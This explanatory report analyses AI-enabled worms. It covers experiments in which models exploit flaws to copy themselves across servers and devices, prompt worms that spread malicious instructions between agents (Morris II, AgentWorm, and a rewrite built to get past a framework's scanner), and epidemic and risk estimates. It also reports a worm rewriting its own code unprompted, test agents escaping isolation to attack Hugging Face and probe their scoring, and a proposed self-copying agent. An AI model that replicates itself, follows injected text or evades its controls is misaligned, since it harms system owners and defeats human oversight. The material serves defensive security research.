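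Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, thinks this was probably the first time an AI model had exploited a flaw to copy itself to a new server. But he told *The Guardian* that such test environments are "like soft jelly in many cases", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thinks a company with even a medium level of monitoring would be a harder target. Air and colleagues likewise describe each website in their paper as a low-difficulty example with a single flaw and no defences.

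O'Reilly also objects that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new victim would be very conspicuous. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* lists the weight file at about 119 GB. A connection of 100 megabits per second could carry 31,000 copies of Slammer every second, but would need over two and a half hours to carry this file.

An attacker can reduce this traffic but not avoid it. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the infected machine. This looks less suspicious than a huge transfer between two servers, but the new machine still has to receive the whole file. Guan and colleagues' worm puts the model only on machines with a suitable GPU, and its copies on other machines send their queries to one of these. O'Reilly's objection is therefore strong against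 a worm that copies its model to every machine it infects, but weaker if the worm's copies share a model.

But Guan and colleagues tested this sharing only in part. They had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so they served all the worm's requests from a common pool outside the network. Each copy passed its requests back along the chain of infection to the first machine. Disconnecting that machine would have cut off every copy's access to the model.

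A separate test examined whether the worm could set up a model on an infected GPU machine when given administrator rights from the start. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, compared with 30 of 32 for installing a copy without a model. However, the 15 main runs did not show a worm sustaining itself on the computing power it had captured.

### Cheap devices and an outside model

Suitable GPUs are expensive, and most of them are in data centres. On 12 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published "AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter", a study of whether a worm could use cheap household devices instead. The study describes three main tests.

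In the first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, Qwen3.5-9B had to set up an inference server, the software that runs a model and answers requests. It succeeded on eight of nine kinds of hardware, including Apple computers, servers with Intel processors, a PC with a gaming graphics card and a small Nvidia board for robots and similar devices. Qwen3.5-9B is a small language model, with 9 billion parameters, another word for weights.

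The second test used 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No box had enough memory for Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion parameters, so the researchers split it among them. The model processes text in layers, and each box held two. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word, so they would take several minutes to write a paragraph of this length.

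The third test measured spread across eight simulated Android devices whose debugging ports, meant for programmers, required no password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Reports differ on whether any other model could do this. Tom's Hardware writes that no other open-weight model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help, while a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, credits "GLM-5.2 and stronger models". Both can be true if the stronger models were not open-weight.

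GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. It takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each device. Like Mirai's spread, the attack depended on an outside machine. Switching off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the attack, because the small models on the devices could not have continued it.

La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the open port makes their result an upper bound on real-world success. They also write that the smallest model able to do the job is still too large to fit on such devices. They expect models of up to 30 billion parameters to be good enough by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate.

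That forecast rests on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability. A model can score higher on such an index without getting better at the long, error-prone work of installing software on an unfamiliar device. A more capable model also would not make the TV boxes any faster.

Outside experts disagreed about how worrying the study is. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found the paper interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was troubled by the idea of a worm that can improvise. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was worth considering, though not as a prediction.

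Martin's criticism fairly describes what the TV boxes did, but it doesn't address the result for eight kinds of hardware. That result matters more for adaptation and doesn't depend on TV boxes.

### How much of the platform barrier is left

Each experiment made a different part of the problem easy.

| Experiment | Way in | Variety of targets | Where the attacking model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Planted weaknesses of many kinds | Several versions of Linux and Windows | On a pool of GPUs outside the network |
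| Air and colleagues, chain of servers | One easy flaw per server | Ubuntu servers with large GPUs | On the infected servers |
| Anthropic, spreading test | An open port | Simulated Android devices | On a separate server |

None of the three shows a worm that breaks into different kinds of machine, runs its own model on them and spreads from those machines to others.

An ordinary Windows worm can fail on another machine because the flaw it exploits is missing, the processor uses different instructions, or the operating system expects different requests. In the experiments, running an AI model weakened all three obstacles, but to different degrees.

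The evidence that such malware can adapt is strongest for machines that lack a particular flaw. Guan and colleagues' worm looked for whatever weakness a machine had, so patching one flaw protected a machine only if it had no other. This undermines the usual calculation of how many machines need a patch, which assumes that one patch makes a machine immune. Some of the planted weaknesses, such as default passwords, are also not flaws that a software update normally removes. But the software flaws were all public, so a machine with current software, sensible settings and good passwords would have given this worm few ways in.

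Michael Bailey pointed out that Mirai needed human work for each new type of processor. Qwen3.5-9B did some of this kind of work when it set up an inference server on eight sorts of hardware. Programmers had already made versions of the server software for common processors, so the model presumably did not have to write its own, but it had to find a suitable version, install it and deal with the errors. Concept reached the Macintosh in a similar way, through Word. An AI worm can use the extensive compatibility that people have built for other purposes, but adapting to a device that nobody has written such software for would be much harder.

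It is least clear whether the malware can adapt to a different operating system. The worm did cross between Linux and Windows, but it used installation tools that its authors had written for that purpose because the model kept failing. It is therefore doubtful that the model would have managed well alone.

The developers of Mirai and Stuxnet had to prepare for each kind of machine in advance. A worm that runs an AI model can do part of that work when it reaches a machine, so unfamiliar machines are less of a barrier to it.

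### Computing power as a limit on spread

Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network. Anthropic estimates that setting up a model on a new device at the speed of its TV boxes would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma. Even 28 hours is about 12,000 times Slammer's doubling time, and it does not include finding the device or transferring the files.

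Early growth in the SIR model is exponential, but in Guan and colleagues' runs it was roughly linear. One likely reason is that the copies shared a fixed amount of computing power, enough for about ten requests at a time in each run. If the number of copies doubles, each copy works half as fast, so the number of new infections per day stays the same. The small size of the network may also have contributed.

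A worm that captures GPUs could escape this limit, but its growth would depend on how many GPUs it finds. In the test network, 5 of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, and that most can hold their model. The estimate doesn't measure how many of those GPUs a worm could reach from an infected office, which may have none of its own.

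TV boxes and similar devices are far more common, but they add very little computing power. Kimwolf, a botnet made up mainly of Android TV boxes, infected more than two million devices. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic calculated that a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma, one for every 15 devices. Together, the copies would do as much work as about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. The estimate assumes the speed that Anthropic measured with the boxes on one local network. Few homes have 15 of them, so the boxes would have to exchange data over the Internet, which is slower.

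Tom's Hardware also calculated that setting up two million devices at 28 hours each would take 6,300 years of work. That makes the threat sound more remote than it is, because the copies would work in parallel. Growing from one device to two million takes about 21 doublings. The researchers expect a doubling time of days, according to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*. At three days per doubling, that would take about two months if growth stayed exponential throughout, but fast early growth is poor evidence that it would.

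A slow worm also gives defenders time to clean up. Anthropic's researchers point to the Mirai outbreak, in which quarantining infected customers cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notice. If the removal rate was constant, an average infection lasted 133 hours with quarantine and 249 hours without notice. Dividing these times by the time a copy needs to set up one successor gives a rough upper limit for R0:

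| Set-up time | R0 at most, with quarantine | R0 at most, without notice |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| 51 hours | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 71 hours | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 150 hours | 0.9 | 1.7 |

With quarantine, a worm that needs 150 hours would die out. The real values would be lower, because the calculation assumes that every attempt works and that finding a target takes no time. Dividing a model among 15 boxes would also interrupt it often. If a box lasts 133 hours on average, one of the 15 drops out about every 9 hours, and the model stops until the worm replaces it, so the worm would have to keep spare boxes ready.

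The calculation assumes that Internet providers can recognise an infected home, as they could with Mirai. This might be easier with an AI worm, since 15 boxes running one model together have to exchange data constantly. Guan and colleagues also see the slow pace as an advantage for defenders, but expect that advantage to shrink as models and hardware become more efficient.

An attacker could avoid much of the slowdown by using the model less. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid worm that runs ordinary code for routine work and calls on the model only when something unexpected happens. On familiar machines, such a worm could be nearly as fast as an ordinary one. *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic's researchers describe a mixture of models on different types of hardware as a more realistic worst case. The experiments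 described here did not include either design, so their speeds are unknown.

### Notes passed from one copy to the next

Anthropic also let Qwen3.5-9B write notes for its successors while it was learning to set up inference servers. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the study, reports that the model's success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed its notes to the next.

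A gain of this size could matter for an outbreak close to the threshold of R0 = 1. Suppose a worm has an R0 of 0.8 when 45% of its set-up attempts succeed. If nothing else changes, a success rate of 61% raises R0 to 1.1, and 84% raises it to 1.5. A worm that would have died out could then spread, if it survived long enough to write useful notes. Similarly, a pathogen that has just entered a new species can start with an R0 below 1 and spread only if it adapts before dying out.

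The SIR model cannot represent this because its β is constant. If the notes are useful, β would increase from one generation to the next, which could partly offset the decline in susceptible machines.

The notes work as a kind of inheritance. Viruses and bacteria mostly adapt through random changes and selection, whereas the model writes its notes based on what went wrong, and its successors start with that information. This can be much faster than selection, because failed attempts also produce useful information to pass on.

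In *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, a response to Anthropic's study, the theoretical biologist alexwasburne points out that tools that replicate are nothing new. Obsidian blades developed into many kinds of knives, spears and swords because people kept copying and changing them. Malware has developed in the same way, with programmers learning from failures, but a program with inherited notes does some of that learning itself.

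How much this helps a worm depends on what the notes contain. A note about a common installation error could help it reach new kinds of machine, but a note about one brand of TV box is useless on a security camera. Notes can also be wrong. Guan and colleagues' model sometimes reported flaws that did not exist, and if a worm wrote down such a mistake, every later copy could waste time on it. Better notes also don't improve the model's reasoning, because its weights stay the same.

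When one copy of Guan and colleagues' worm found a password, it sent the password to all the others, including copies that were not its descendants. This is similar to how bacteria pass genes to their neighbours, and it spreads a discovery faster than inheritance can. It works only while the copies can communicate, so dividing a network into separate parts would limit both this sharing and the worm's access to new machines.

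The worm also rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts, although the researchers had not told it to improve itself. If it copied the altered code to the next machine, the new copy would inherit the change like a mutation, though one made for a purpose. The experiment was not designed to test whether such changes helped the worm spread. Because the worm could change any software on a machine it controlled, the researchers put all the barriers that kept it inside the test network on the host computers that ran the virtual machines. The worm had no access to those hosts.

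## Do malicious instructions spread between AI agents like an infection?

In laboratory tests, malicious instructions have spread from one AI agent to the next, in one case along chains of 20 agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send e-mails, edit files or run commands. A prompt worm is text that makes an agent carry out an instruction and pass the same text on to other agents. Epidemic equations describe the spread of prompt worms well when similar agents meet at random. They are much less reliable for the agents people use, which differ in their models, memories and permissions.

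### How text can act as a worm

Suppose Priya has an AI assistant that reads her e-mail and drafts her replies. She receives a message with a paragraph instructing the assistant to repeat that paragraph in every reply. The language model gets Priya's request and the message as one text, and has no reliable way to tell instructions from information. If it treats the paragraph as an instruction, her next reply contains it. If the person who gets the reply has a similar assistant, the cycle can start again.

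Security researchers call the first part of this attack prompt injection. The attack becomes a worm only if the agent also copies the malicious instructions to a place where another agent will read them, such as an e-mail or a group chat.

The attack doesn't rely on a software flaw in the usual sense. The assistant only reads mail and drafts replies, as Priya allowed it to, so there is no single mistake that a patch could fix. Macro viruses also travelled in documents, but Word could distinguish a macro from ordinary text and refuse to run it, whereas any sentence a language model reads might be an instruction.

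A prompt worm can be a few paragraphs long because the victim's agent supplies the model, whereas Guan and colleagues' worm had to install or borrow one. But a prompt worm can't infect a computer that has no agent.

### Morris II

Stav Cohen (not the Cohen who wrote the first virus), Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built an early prompt worm and named it Morris II after the worm of 1988. To avoid releasing it on a real service, they wrote their own e-mail assistant and gave it 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. Before drafting an e-mail, the assistant searched the employee's mailbox for relevant messages and passed them to the model. The worm could spread only if the search found it and the model then copied it into the draft.

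When the search returned 20 messages, about one in five replies contained both the worm and private information from the employee's other mail. But this rate may depend on the mailboxes being small. Each held about 100 messages, so a message picked at random would be among the 20 a fifth of the time. In a mailbox of 10,000, that would happen once in 500 searches. A worm would then have to resemble the user's current topic much more closely than most messages do.

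An attacker can make the search more likely to find a worm by choosing suitable words. When the search returned 70% of the mailbox, it found the worm 77% of the time if the worm began with a paragraph about Enron, but only 20% of the time if it began with a greeting.

The researchers also passed the worm along chains of 20 employees. More than 90% of copies still worked up to the 11th hop, and 40% to 80% at the 20th, depending on how many other messages the model had to read. However, they placed the worm among the retrieved messages at every hop, so they tested only whether the model would copy it, not whether it would be retrieved.

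Cohen and colleagues call the worm "zero-click". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link, but the application must store, retrieve and process the message automatically. In Cohen and colleagues' scenario, the user also sends the draft, and anyone who read it first would see a strange block of text.

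The worm's reach would depend on how many people use such assistants. Suppose someone sends 50 e-mails while the worm is in their mailbox, and ten of those e-mails carry it. If half of the ten recipients have a vulnerable assistant, R0 is 5. If only one in 20 does, R0 is 0.5 and the worm dies out.

The researchers built a filter that compares the text going into the model with the text coming out and raises an alarm if they are too similar. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. At that rate, a company that generates 10,000 drafts a day would get 150 false alarms daily. The filter looks for copying, which every prompt worm has to do in some form, but a worm that still works after a model has paraphrased it would probably be harder to catch.

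Other researchers soon looked beyond e-mail. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) credits Lee and Tiwari with the idea of "prompt infection" between cooperating agents. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) surveys 36 incidents involving malicious prompts and classifies three as worms. One of them, a demonstration called AgentHopper, spread between AI coding assistants through the shared folders where programmers keep their code.

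### AgentWorm

Morris II had no effect until a search found it. A worm can persist much more reliably in many newer agents, because they keep instructions in files that they read every time they start. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenClaw, a free agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. Owners run it on their own computers and can connect it to chat services, where it may interact with other people's agents.

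In the tests, an infected agent persuaded another agent in the same chat to add the worm's text to its own configuration file. The text contained instructions to run a command each time the agent started and to pass the text on. No agent removed the text in 90 trials with five restarts each.

The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five language models and counted a trial as a success if the agent saved the text, ran the command and passed the text on. The success rate was 63% overall and ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. The worm succeeded more often when it arrived in an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace (82%) than in a direct message (55%) or on a web page (51%).

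An infected agent could try up to three times. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this raised the success rate from 54% to 78%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated attempts can weaken a model's safeguards. But extra attempts raise the success rate even if the safeguards don't weaken, and three independent attempts would have raised it to 90%.

In tests of chains of up to five hops, malicious instructions travelled an average of 4.8 hops through add-ons, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. They travelled the shortest distance through direct messages because each model reworded the text, so a firm order gradually became a vague suggestion. The other two routes passed on a link to the same page or add-on, which kept the text exact. But defenders could remove that page or add-on, as npm's operators could with Shai-Hulud's packages.

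Zhang and colleagues tested OpenClaw's own security settings with four of the models:

| Setting | Saved the text | Ran the command | Passed the text on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limits on commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting which commands an agent could run prevented the harm but hardly slowed the spread, so the agents became like carriers without symptoms. A sandbox worked because it discarded any changes to the configuration file. Written rules were less effective, even when they told agents not to change their own files at someone else's request. The strictest rules lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%.

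The researchers found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, and none had the sandbox switched on. Many of these files were templates or backups, so they may not represent the 40,000 active installations.

The paper also forecasts the spread using the SIS epidemic model, assuming that each agent meets five others per cycle of interaction. If owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, 95% to 97% of agents end up infected, depending on which AI model they run on. If owners clean up half of the infected agents per cycle, the range is 37% to 58%.

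The forecast depends heavily on the assumption of five contacts per cycle. With one contact and the faster clean-up, the worm dies out. Agents in a group chat also tend to meet the same few others, which would slow the worm as it slowed diskette viruses. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, because real chats contain other messages and people who might notice something odd.

### From one framework to another

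OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools and memory. When Zhang and colleagues tried their add-on with Hermes, the framework's security scanner blocked the original harmful commands every time. The researchers adapted the attack themselves, as people did when they wrote versions of Mirai for different processors. Their rewrite, designed to get past the scanner, succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw.

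In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) report a worm that crossed between frameworks without such changes. They tested three frameworks, which they don't name because the developers were still working on fixes. Agents on these frameworks wake at regular intervals and read a file of pending tasks. Once the worm's text was in that file, the agent read it and passed it on without human action.

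The worm completed a chain of three hops on each framework and another across different frameworks. An automated process had prepared its text to survive summarising and rewording, to which AgentWorm's direct messages were vulnerable. Both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied in every trial, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials. The researchers had also chosen frameworks with persistent files and chat connections, so the systems the worm crossed between already shared the features it needed.

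On one framework, turning off messaging stopped the spread but left the agent infected. Turning off file writing kept the malicious text from persisting, but the agent could still pass it on. This seems to conflict with AgentWorm's sandbox result. One possible explanation is that Zhang and colleagues measured spread in a new chat, after the sandbox had discarded the text, so their test would miss an agent that passed it on straight away.

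Zha and Wang propose a defence that tracks which text came from outside. An agent that has read such text can no longer take risky actions, such as messaging other agents. They prove that this stops persistent worms if the tracking is complete, and it blocked every attack they tried on one framework. They say normal work continued, but give no measurements. The defence could severely limit an agent whose whole job is to read and answer messages from strangers.

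### The Agent Smith equation

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents an explicit epidemic model for agents. The agents could read images as well as text, and each kept an album of recent images. In every round, the researchers paired the agents at random, with one asking a question and the other answering. The questioner chose an image from its album and sent it with the question. The researchers altered one image slightly so that agents would nearly always choose it and would produce harmful text when they saw it.

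Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image. A pair has an infected questioner and a clean answerer with probability *c*(1 − *c*), and the image infects the answerer with probability β. There are half as many pairs as agents, so the infected share rises by β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 per round. If infected agents lose the image with probability γ per round, then:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

This is the SIS equation with an infection rate of β/2, so R0 is β/(2γ). The image spreads if β is more than twice γ, and the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

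In a simulation with a million agents, nearly all were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. The paper describes an attack that starts from a single agent, but the researchers began this run with the image in 1,024 albums to save computing time. Early on, the number of infected agents grows by at most half per round, so starting from one agent would have added at least 17 rounds.

The equation suits this simulation because the researchers built in the equation's assumptions. Agents are paired at random, so mixing is homogeneous, and they all use the same model and album size, so β and γ are similar for every agent.

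Even so, assuming a constant recovery rate γ can give badly wrong predictions. An agent receives an image every second round on average, so an album that holds two images should lose the harmful one after about four rounds. That makes γ about 0.25, and the infected share should then settle at 50% or less. In the simulations with such albums, the share passed 90% within 24 rounds, probably because infected agents kept receiving fresh copies of the image.

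Deployed agents break more of these assumptions. AgentWorm's success rate differed by a factor of two between models, and its text stayed in a configuration file until somebody removed it, so γ depends on when the owner does that. Restricting permissions also lowers R0. With β = 1 and room for ten images, γ is about 0.05 and R0 is 10, but R0 falls to 1 if only one agent in ten may send messages to others.

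Text instructions infected none of the agents in Gu and colleagues' tests, but two years later such instructions worked well on OpenClaw. Newer models are much better at following long instructions, which may make them easier to infect.

### What counts as a species here?

The altered image can probably infect only particular models, much as a pathogen may infect only particular species or an exploit may work on only one program. Gu and colleagues infected a population in which half of the agents used one model and half another, but they had designed the image using both, so the test doesn't show that an image can spread to a model it wasn't made for.

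Text crosses between models much more easily, because they all read natural language. Language is their common platform, as Word was for the Concept virus. But a shared language only lets an agent read the worm's text. The framework determines whether the agent can save the text, reread it later and send it to other agents.

For prompt worms written as text, the framework therefore seems the closest thing to a host species. Changing the model altered AgentWorm's success rate but never reduced it to zero, whereas turning on the sandbox did so with every model tested. Unlike a species, a framework can become resistant overnight if its developers change the default settings.

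### Agents that copy their own configuration

Some AI safety researchers have proposed a variant called a personality self-replicator. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, and anyone can download the rest of the software. An agent with access to a hosting account could rent a server, install the software, copy its files there and start a second agent with the same instructions. The model weights that Palisade's agents copied took up about two million times as much space as these text files.

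An agent that spread by copying itself to new servers would not infect anybody else's agent, so its spread would not slow as susceptible agents ran out. Money and access would limit it instead, because each copy needs a server and a model. Hosting companies and AI companies could cut off copies they recognised, though an agent using an open-weight model on hidden servers would be harder to stop. Agents can also edit their own files, so versions that spread better could become more common. This threat has been proposed, but no outbreak has been recorded so far.

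### Behaviour that spreads without a copy

Harmful behaviour can also spread among agents when no text or program copies itself. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated in a security test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They read one another's messages and took up a shared project of finding out how the test's automatic scoring worked. Part of the rise in the number of agents involved came from new batches that OpenAI started on 10 and 11 July, even though a graph of the rise might look like an epidemic curve.

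## How should the risk from AI-enabled worms be estimated?

An estimate of the risk from AI-enabled worms has to cover whether anyone will release one, how fast it could spread, and how much it would harm victims. Projections of speed alone are easy to make because they need only a few laboratory measurements and an assumed doubling rate, but they can be too high by a factor of hundreds.

### 13,000 copies in twelve hours

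Palisade Research published a simulator with its experiment on self-replicating AI agents. It uses the experiment's replication times and success rates, lets every copy make further copies, and assumes that targets never run out. In this simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 replicas within twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Air and colleagues describe the simulator in an appendix to their paper but don't give this number there.

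Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the projection of 13,000 copies in 12 hours. Growing from one copy to 13,000 takes 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes. Each hop in Palisade's chain of servers took about that long, so the projection amounts to every copy making another copy in the time of one hop. Slightly shorter attempts that sometimes fail give about the same result. With Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.81 per round and reaches about 13,300 after 16 rounds of 45 minutes.

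Small changes in the success rate have a large effect because growth compounds. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that completed the chain, had a 33% success rate. At that rate and 50 minutes per attempt, one copy becomes about 60 in twelve hours. In a harder test, each new copy also had to launch the next attack without help from the researchers' software. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B managed this in 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, one copy becomes about two in the same twelve hours.

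Using Opus's success rate for every copy is also a problem, because the copies that Opus installed ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeded only 19% of the time in its own runs. If one Opus agent keeps attacking with an 81% success rate while its Qwen copies succeed 19% of the time, there are about 50 copies after twelve hours.

Unlike the simulator, the SIS equation can account for a limited number of targets and for owners who remove the copies. The table shows the number of copies running after twelve hours at the simulator's growth rate (β = 0.79 per hour).

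| Average time before removal | Unlimited targets | 10,000 targets | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 13,000 | 5,700 | 930 |
| 10 days | 12,400 | 5,500 | 920 |
| 6 hours | 1,800 | 1,400 | 540 |
| 2 hours | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| 1 hour | Dies out | Dies out | Dies out |

Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Detection that slow would make almost no difference in the first twelve hours. To stop the outbreak, owners would have to remove copies within 76 minutes on average. They might detect a copy sooner than an ordinary intruder because of the huge file transfer, but companies that work with AI routinely move such files.

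Nobody knows which column is closest to reality. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding servers with suitable GPUs that the agent can reach and break into, but they didn't test this. The Decoder reports that the researchers call the 13,000 an upper limit.

### Who could release a worm, and who would?

Even an accurate growth curve starts with a worm that somebody has already released. Halstead and Righetti start earlier, with the people who might release one. They divide possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and estimate for each class:

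expected damage = capability × willingness × damage

Capability is the probability that an attacker in the class could launch such a worm within a year if they wanted to. Willingness is the probability that at least one attacker in the class would do it if they could. Multiplying the two gives *p*, the chance of an attack from that class in a given year. The chance of an attack from any class is then:

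P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Each bracket is the chance that one class does not attack, so the product is the chance that nobody does. Adding the five probabilities would double-count years in which two classes attack. The calculation covers only the first major worm of the year, because that attack could prompt companies to improve their security or inspire imitators.

The report covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. It leaves out worms that can change their own code after release, so the model doesn't cover the worm that Guan and colleagues tested in 2026. The model is about people who use AI to write an otherwise ordinary worm.

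Past worms provide some evidence of people's willingness to release them. Halstead and Righetti use Tom Johansmeyer's dataset of 17 major worms from 1998 to 2023. Lone hackers launched many of the early ones, some apparently to cause destruction or to show off. With perhaps a million hobbyists in the world, at least one would very likely release a destructive worm if they could.

Criminal groups and states have more to lose. Conficker's creators never used their botnet for a major attack, apparently because it had attracted too much attention from the authorities. NotPetya damaged companies in Russia, the country that released it. Worms have also been a poor way for North Korea to make money. WannaCry's payment addresses received about $250,000, while a targeted attack on Bangladesh's central bank brought in $81 million.

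### Are elite exploits the bottleneck?

Halstead and Righetti think that if so many people would release a destructive worm, the main thing stopping them is the difficulty of developing an elite exploit. Their definition requires, among other things, that the exploit work on more than 10 million systems. According to press reports, the NSA's analysts spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, the exploit used in WannaCry. If between one and five people worked on it, developing it cost roughly $180,000 to $910,000. By contrast, software that encrypts a victim's files sells for about $1,000.

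Brokers offer $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, which suggests that lone hackers can't develop one. If lone hackers could, so many exploits would be for sale that the price would collapse.

The timing of past attacks also fits. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only worms in Johansmeyer's dataset after 2008, and both followed the leak of the NSA's exploits. Another worm, EternalRocks, appeared a month after the leak and used seven of the leaked tools, though it didn't damage data.

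But the leak is also evidence that building the rest of the worm is a second bottleneck. Anyone could download the exploits, and thousands of hackers presumably had the motive to use them, yet North Korea and Russia released the two destructive worms. Even North Korea's had serious errors in its code. Owners were already installing the patch, so lone hackers had only a few months, and they might have succeeded with a full year. Still, many of them would fail if an AI model could develop elite exploits but not help with the rest of the worm. Halstead and Righetti think a model that was good at developing exploits would probably be good at the rest too, since both depend on general programming ability.

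An attacker might also succeed without an elite exploit, for example by combining several weaker ones or tricking users into visiting an infected website. Experts who spoke to Live Science about Palisade's study were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about AI going out of control by itself. A test for elite exploits could miss such attacks.

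### The survey and its estimates

Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, of whom only four were experts. Respondents compared a world in which AI improved no further with one in which access to AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. They were asked to assume by default that anyone could download the models and that no safeguards applied.

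In the second scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of total expected damage from all worms that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The risk model, which counts only the first major worm, gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with wide intervals.

The report's parameters show where such numbers come from. These are Halstead and Righetti's own median estimates without further progress in AI:

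| Attackers | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Lone professionals | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Groups of about ten | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| The most capable states | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Combining the last column with the formula gives a 4.2% chance of an attack in a year. If the attack did as much damage as NotPetya, about $10 billion, the expected loss would be 0.042 × $10 billion, or $420 million a year. Nearly all of this expected loss comes from states, because the hobbyists and lone professionals are willing to carry out an attack but lack the ability.

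Suppose that AI raises the lone professionals' chance of developing an elite exploit to 25% and changes nothing else. Their chance of an attack becomes 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85 = 1.7%, and the total rises to 5.8%, a 40% increase that is far smaller than the survey's. If AI also raised their chance of completing the rest of the worm from 8% to 50%, the total would be 14%, more than three times the baseline. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps with the supposedly easier tasks.

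Halstead and Righetti roughly estimate that a worst-case version of the 2017 worms would cause $100 billion in damage. At that figure, these two variants add about $1.6 billion and $10 billion a year, which is close to the range Halstead and Righetti report.

The intervals are wide even before accounting for AI. For states such as North Korea, the authors' 90% interval for developing an elite exploit runs from 5% to 60%. Using the low end of every interval gives a 1% chance of an attack in a year, and using the high ends gives 8%. If the damage is between $1 billion and $100 billion, the expected loss is between $10 million and $8 billion a year. Reaching either extreme would require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction.

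Halstead and Righetti write that they, the experts and the superforecasters broadly agree on the size of the risk. Their answers to the separate questions are much further apart. Multiplying the experts' median answers gives a 38% chance of an attack in a year without further AI progress, and the superforecasters' give 26%, compared with the authors' 4.2%. (The product of medians can differ from the median of each person's own product, so this is only a rough comparison.)

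The experts' figure is higher mostly because they put the chance that at least one of the most capable states would be willing to launch such an attack at 35%, while the authors put it at 3%. The experts' answers imply an attack about every three years, but NotPetya is the only example in 26 years. This record supports the lower number, although a major war could quickly make it out of date.

### What the estimates leave out

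The survey predates Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. When Halstead and Righetti collected the answers, leading models were good at finding flaws but weak at turning them into exploits. They write that models became dramatically better at writing exploits in 2026 with Mythos. The median expert had expected AI to enable lone hackers to develop elite exploits in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. They did not think AI had enabled this yet, because Anthropic had not released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they found it hard to rule out that such a version would.

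The damage estimates assume AI has already reached this level, so a change in the expected date doesn't by itself make them wrong. But people who had seen Mythos might have given different answers about how much AI would help each kind of attacker.

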